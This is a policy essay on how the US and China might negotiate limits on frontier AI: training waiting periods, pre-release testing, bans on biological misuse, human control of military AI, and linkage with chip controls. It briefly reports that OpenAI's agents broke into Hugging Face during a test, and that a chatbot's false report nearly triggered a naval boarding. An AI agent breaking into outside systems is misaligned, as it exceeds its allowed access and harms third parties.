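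By September some company leaders already wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up work on its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

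In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

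Suppose a developer would otherwise finish a much stronger model every 120 days. A 75-day wait would stretch the interval to 195 days and cut output from about 3 generations a year to about 1.9. A 14-day wait would cut it to about 2.7. The slowdown would be smaller if staff used the time well, since they could keep working with older models. But a developer that secretly skipped a 75-day wait while its rival complied could be more than a generation ahead within a year.

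The rival would find this hard to notice, because it can see when a model goes on sale but not whether engineers have been using it internally for two months. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but outsiders had to take his word for it. Embedded evaluators could check such a claim, but the best-known candidates, such as METR, are American, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them. It would also have to let comparable evaluators into Chinese companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends speeding up work on verification technology, which the two countries could do openly before they agree on anything.

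Secret exploration could help most with the question of whether to slow down at all. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to raise that question in the September dialogue, but no public account shows that they did. BigGo Finance reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he called himself an opponent of strong regulation meant to suppress super intelligence and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." A Trump envoy could hardly propose a 75-day wait in public, but could privately ask what China would do if American companies waited, and deny having offered anything.

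The rule itself would have to be public, because thousands of engineers would work under it and that is too many people to keep a secret. Companies would also need legal protection, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The governments could still keep the evaluators' reports, the location of chips and the plans for each training run confidential.

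### Testing before release

American rules for testing new models are partly secret. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Amodei wanted the tests to be compulsory and to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The day after the order, OpenAI published a plan to strengthen the federal testing centre and replace state laws with a national law based on them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

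The framework soon stopped looking voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not create one. The administration was still withholding details of the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

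The administration has good reason to hide the test questions. But if it also hides the rule, Chinese negotiators won't know what Washington would be promising, or American companies what would get a model blocked. China has handled this better in one respect, because its standards body published detailed instructions in 2024. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern political content, so the standard would be a poor basis for a joint rule, but it shows that a government can publish a test's requirements and keep the results private.

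The Trump administration did publish a different set of promises, a voluntary accord on super intelligence that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it is binding, a foreign government has little reason to rely on it, because a company could drop a voluntary audit without breaking any law.

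A US–China agreement on testing hardly needs a back-channel. Both governments already require or ask their companies to test models, so neither would concede much by promising to continue. Closed sessions of the acknowledged dialogue would be private enough for them to compare awkward experiences, such as what happened when a government blocked a release. The agreement should publicly name the risks that developers must test for and the bodies responsible, but the hazardous test questions, raw results and any unfixed flaws could stay confidential. Each government would test its own companies' models, since neither would hand an unreleased model to the other.

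Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish summaries of their tests, so an international promise to do the same would reveal little new information. The bigger weakness is that a release rule doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test rather than serving customers.

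### Biological weapons

Trump and Xi had talked about AI and biology months before Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support, allies* (Salvador, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in May that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" in areas that included biology.

An AI clause banning governments from making biological weapons would mostly repeat an old promise, and it would not make a hidden state programme easier to find. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and forbids developing or stockpiling such weapons by any method. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators spent years on a protocol for checking compliance,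 but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

The more useful promise would be to stop private users from getting this kind of help from a model. Neither government wants a terrorist group to start an epidemic anywhere. Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent. Since 2004, it has required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The five permanent members worked on the text privately for months. The council then held an open debate, where Pakistan and other governments objected that it was acting like a world legislature. The sponsors revised the draft, and the council adopted it unanimously. Pakistan made a related complaint about AI safety measures in 2026, so a similar open debate would probably be worth the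 delay.

The two governments could negotiate this ban openly from the start, because each has already renounced the weapons and would lose nothing by agreeing publicly. The dangerous material must stay confidential: the test questions, the lists of knowledge that models should not reveal, and reports of what particular users tried to do.

Open-weight models are the difficult part. A user who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so the developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to take the dangerous knowledge out of it or withhold the weights. Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American companies do, so this restriction would fall more heavily on China, and Chinese officials might prefer to discuss it in private. Once the restriction was in force, though, compliance would be unusually easy to check, because each side can already test the other's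 released models.

### Military use

Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons followed a public request. That May, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and he invited China and Russia to do the same. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle when they met in Peru, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. A month later, Congress wrote a similar principle into an American defence law.

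Bessent announced the November 2026 understanding on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne, he gave three descriptions of it in the interview that don't match. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. The first version could forbid a warship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot. The other two would probably allow it.

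| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Both governments, in writing | Bessent, in a television interview |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only major ones |
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" |
| Did China confirm it? | Yes | Not publicly by 5 December |

China has not denied Bessent's account, but Xinhua's readout left it out. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing also made no immediate comment when the White House announced the incident channel in September. But Beijing published its own version of that agreement the next day, and more than two weeks have passed since Shenzhen. Xi may have agreed only in general terms, and Bessent may have made the agreement sound more definite than it was. Or Xi may have thought the exchange was private, in which case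 Bessent's interview gave Chinese officials a reason to say less next time.

As the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes, neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The word "involved" is weak, because people were involved at every step when a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. To prevent such a mistake, a rule would have to specify what a person must check before acting on an AI's conclusion.

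A government cannot verify from outside that a person controls its rival's nuclear launches. It would have to study the rival's command system, which is among the last things either side would show. A promise of human control is still worth making in public, because both sides have their own reasons to honor it and because officers and future leaders will know about it. Closed talks between the two militaries would be the right place to discuss which weapons a wider rule covers, since a general who asks for an exception reveals something about how the weapon works. Each government can keep its procedures secret, even from the other.

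### How the four limits compare

| | Slowing training | Testing before release | Biological misuse | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people must comply? | Thousands, in companies and data centres | Thousands, mainly in companies | Staff of every capable developer, including open ones | Few for nuclear launch, very many for all operations |
| Can the rival observe compliance? | Barely, without inspectors | Partly, by testing released models | Mostly for released models, hardly for state programmes | Hardly at all |
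| What would disclosure give away? | Chips, plans and the size of a lead | Test questions and unrepaired flaws | Knowledge that helps an attacker | Command procedures and weaknesses |
| Do companies need a law? | Yes | Yes, if tests are compulsory | Probably | No for the armed forces |
| How urgent is it? | Disputed, but rising | High | High | High in a crisis |
| Channel that fits | Secret exploration, public rule, closed checks | Acknowledged closed talks, public rule | Public talks, closed session on open weights | Public principle, closed military talks |

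A high score on one row can't make up for a low one on another. If thousands of people must follow a rule, governments have to publish it even if doing so reveals something sensitive, and they can only choose how much detail to include.

The choice of channel is hardest for limits on training, because an ordinary private meeting might work as well as a back-channel. Bessent and He Lifeng could discuss a waiting period without hiding that they had met, and a leak would then expose an idea instead of a secret negotiation. A back-channel would be better only if the acknowledged meetings included too many colleagues for anyone to speak freely, or if reporters routinely asked afterward whether slowing training had come up.

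Urgency can also favor either channel. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei thinks, two governments may not have months for exploratory talks in secret. But public talks could stall at once and take even longer. A sensible compromise would be to start the uncontroversial work publicly and set a deadline for the secret talks.

The hard question about military use is whether to publish a promise that nobody can check. A narrow promise that humans will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons does little harm if a government secretly breaks it, because the other side will not have disarmed in return. A broad promise covering all military operations is riskier, because a commander might rely on it in a crisis and assume that a human must have ordered an unexplained attack.

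### A staged design

The separate answers suggest a way of combining channels for a limit that needs all of them. A waiting period for training could go through four stages:

1. **Secret exploration.** Two or three envoys and a couple of engineers from each side find out whether a deal is possible. They promise nothing, and they stop on an agreed date, perhaps after 60 days.
2. **A public commitment.** Both governments publish the same text in both languages on the same day. It says how long developers must wait, which models count as much stronger, and what would be a breach.
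3. **Confidential annexes.** These list the data centres that each side has declared, the test questions, and what inspectors may see.
4. **A closed compliance body.** Officials and engineers from both countries meet regularly to raise complaints in private, as the American and Soviet delegations did over the SALT agreements.

Before the text is published, each government would have to bring in the people it had left out of the exploratory talks. In the United States, these would include members of Congress from both parties. Parekh notes that the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so a White House that consulted only Republicans now might soon need votes from the Democrats it had ignored.

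The annexes may explain how to check the public promise, but they must not add or cancel any promises. Otherwise a government could publicly promise a 75-day wait and exempt half its developers in an annex that voters would never see. American law already requires the administration to send most texts of this kind to Congress, which gives legislators a chance to enforce this rule.

The compliance body should handle complaints privately so that a developer missing a deadline by a day doesn't cause a diplomatic crisis, but it shouldn't be able to keep a serious violation private indefinitely. The agreement could let either side go public if the body had not settled a complaint within 30 days. The body could also publish how many complaints it had received and resolved, without naming companies. Since models change quickly, the governments would have to review the definitions at least once a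 year.

The first stage is optional, since governments negotiated the 1963 test ban in talks they had announced beforehand. A limit on biological misuse could also start at the second stage.

### Two objections to the design

Supporters of open diplomacy would object that the engineers in secret talks would probably come from the leading companies or have close ties to them, while smaller developers, independent scientists and voters would be left out. The companies could then write a rule that suited them and present it to everyone else as finished. A staged process also makes each later stage less open than it looks, because negotiators who have spent 60 days on a compromise will resist changing it. Open methods have also worked. Dean publicly asked China for its promise on nuclear weapons, and Washington got it six months later, despite many other quarrels between the two countries.

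This objection is right about most of the limits. Neither release testing nor a ban on biological misuse needs to be explored in secret, and a government that hid such talks would lose trust for no benefit. But the nuclear promise is weaker evidence about training, because it didn't require either country to stop anything it was known to be doing. A waiting period would hold back some of the most valuable companies in the world. If Trump reacted to the first public mention of one by promising never to accept it, the talks would end before anyone knew what China would offer.

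Other critics expect no channel to produce a deal worth having. They could point out that if one side secretly broke a limit, the more honest side would be hurt, that the technology for checking compliance is not ready, and that American strength depends on staying ahead. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Even supporters of pacing disagree about the basic terms of a deal. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, but Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

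There may be no limit that both governments would accept. Suppose Washington would accept a limit only if it kept a lead of at least six months, and Beijing only if the lead shrank to three months or less. No deal would satisfy both, even if they negotiated in secret. Slowing both countries equally would make the problem worse for China. At half today's speed, a six-month American lead would become a twelve-month lead, because China would need twice as long to cover the same distance.

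Private talks may still be worth trying because neither government knows the least the other would accept, and both may change their minds after a serious accident. A few weeks of talks would take little effort and might show that the gap is smaller than it appears from public speeches. They might also show that the gap can't be closed, which would be useful to learn before a president risked political support on a treaty. One side could prolong the talks to delay the other's precautions, but setting an end date and refusing to slow anything down during the talks would limit this risk.

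Even a domestic limit on the pace of AI development has little support outside Anthropic so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals met with little enthusiasm. A government cannot credibly offer a rival a limit that its own legislature won't impose.

### Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

If equal slowing leaves China further behind in time, Beijing will want something in exchange, and it has long asked for looser controls on AI chips. The September summit left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Ng found the chip dispute still open after Shenzhen.

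Linking a slowdown in AI development to looser chip controls could make a deal possible. Suppose the slowdown is worth 4 to the United States and −2 to China, and looser chip controls are worth −3 to the United States and 5 to China. Each government would refuse one of these separately, but together they are worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China, so both should accept. If the chip concession also did the American president 3 points of political damage once voters and Congress heard of it, the package would be worth −2 to him and he would refuse. He would accept it only if it stayed secret, and it could not, because the Commerce Department publishes its export rules, chip makers report their sales to shareholders, and Chinese companies would soon be training models on the new hardware.

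Publicity can undo a bargain that links a concession on one issue to a benefit on another. In the early 1970s Senator Henry Jackson wanted to withhold normal trade terms from the Soviet Union unless it let more Jews emigrate. Moscow had quietly allowed many more to leave, and Kissinger passed on private assurances that this would continue. The Soviet leaders were willing to make this concession as long as nobody presented it as a condition of trade. In October 1974 Jackson published an exchange of letters with Kissinger and announced a benchmark of 60,000 emigrants a year. The Soviet government denied having given any such assurance, and in January 1975 it cancelled the trade agreement. Congress had also put a low ceiling on loans to Moscow, which made the agreement less attractive. Emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

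Xi could react in the same way if an American president boasted of trading chips for Chinese restraint. In Washington, the package would face opposition from several sides, because people who would welcome one half of it tend to dislike the other. Amodei, one of the most prominent American supporters of coordination with China, wants to maintain export controls. Nvidia would gain from looser controls but has little reason to want slower training.

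It is also unclear how much Washington has left to offer. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for it while they tried to develop their own. If he is right, more H200s would be a weak inducement. Beijing would prefer better chips or renewed access to rented chips abroad, but offering either would provoke a bigger fight in Congress. The value of any offer will fall as Chinese chips improve, although Bessent thinks they are many years behind.

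Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, rather than offer a gift, to get a mutual deal. Tighter chip controls are an obvious way to carry out such a threat. Xi could give way to a private threat more easily than to a public one, for the reasons Kurizaki described. But the administration tightened the controls three days before Shenzhen without publicly tying them to any demand about AI safety, and a penalty imposed whatever China does gives it no reason to change course.

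A standstill might be the most that both countries could defend in public. The United States would promise not to tighten its controls while China observed the limit on training, and the promise would lapse if inspectors found a serious violation. Suppose the loss to the United States were 1 instead of 3, the value to China were 3, and the political damage to the president were 2 instead of 3. The package would then be worth 1 to each side even after publication. A standstill would not send China better chips, so critics would have less to attack. The United States could also reverse it easily, whereas no government can recall chips that a company has already delivered. The weakness is that Congress could break the president's promise by passing stricter controls.

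Envoys could explore a standstill in secret, but they should publish it with the limit, because a hidden link between the two would look much worse when it came out. If neither leader is willing to do that, it would be better to keep chips out of the talks, as Greer did in New York. The two governments could still agree on testing and biological misuse, where China needs no compensation, but they would probably have to give up on slowing training for now.
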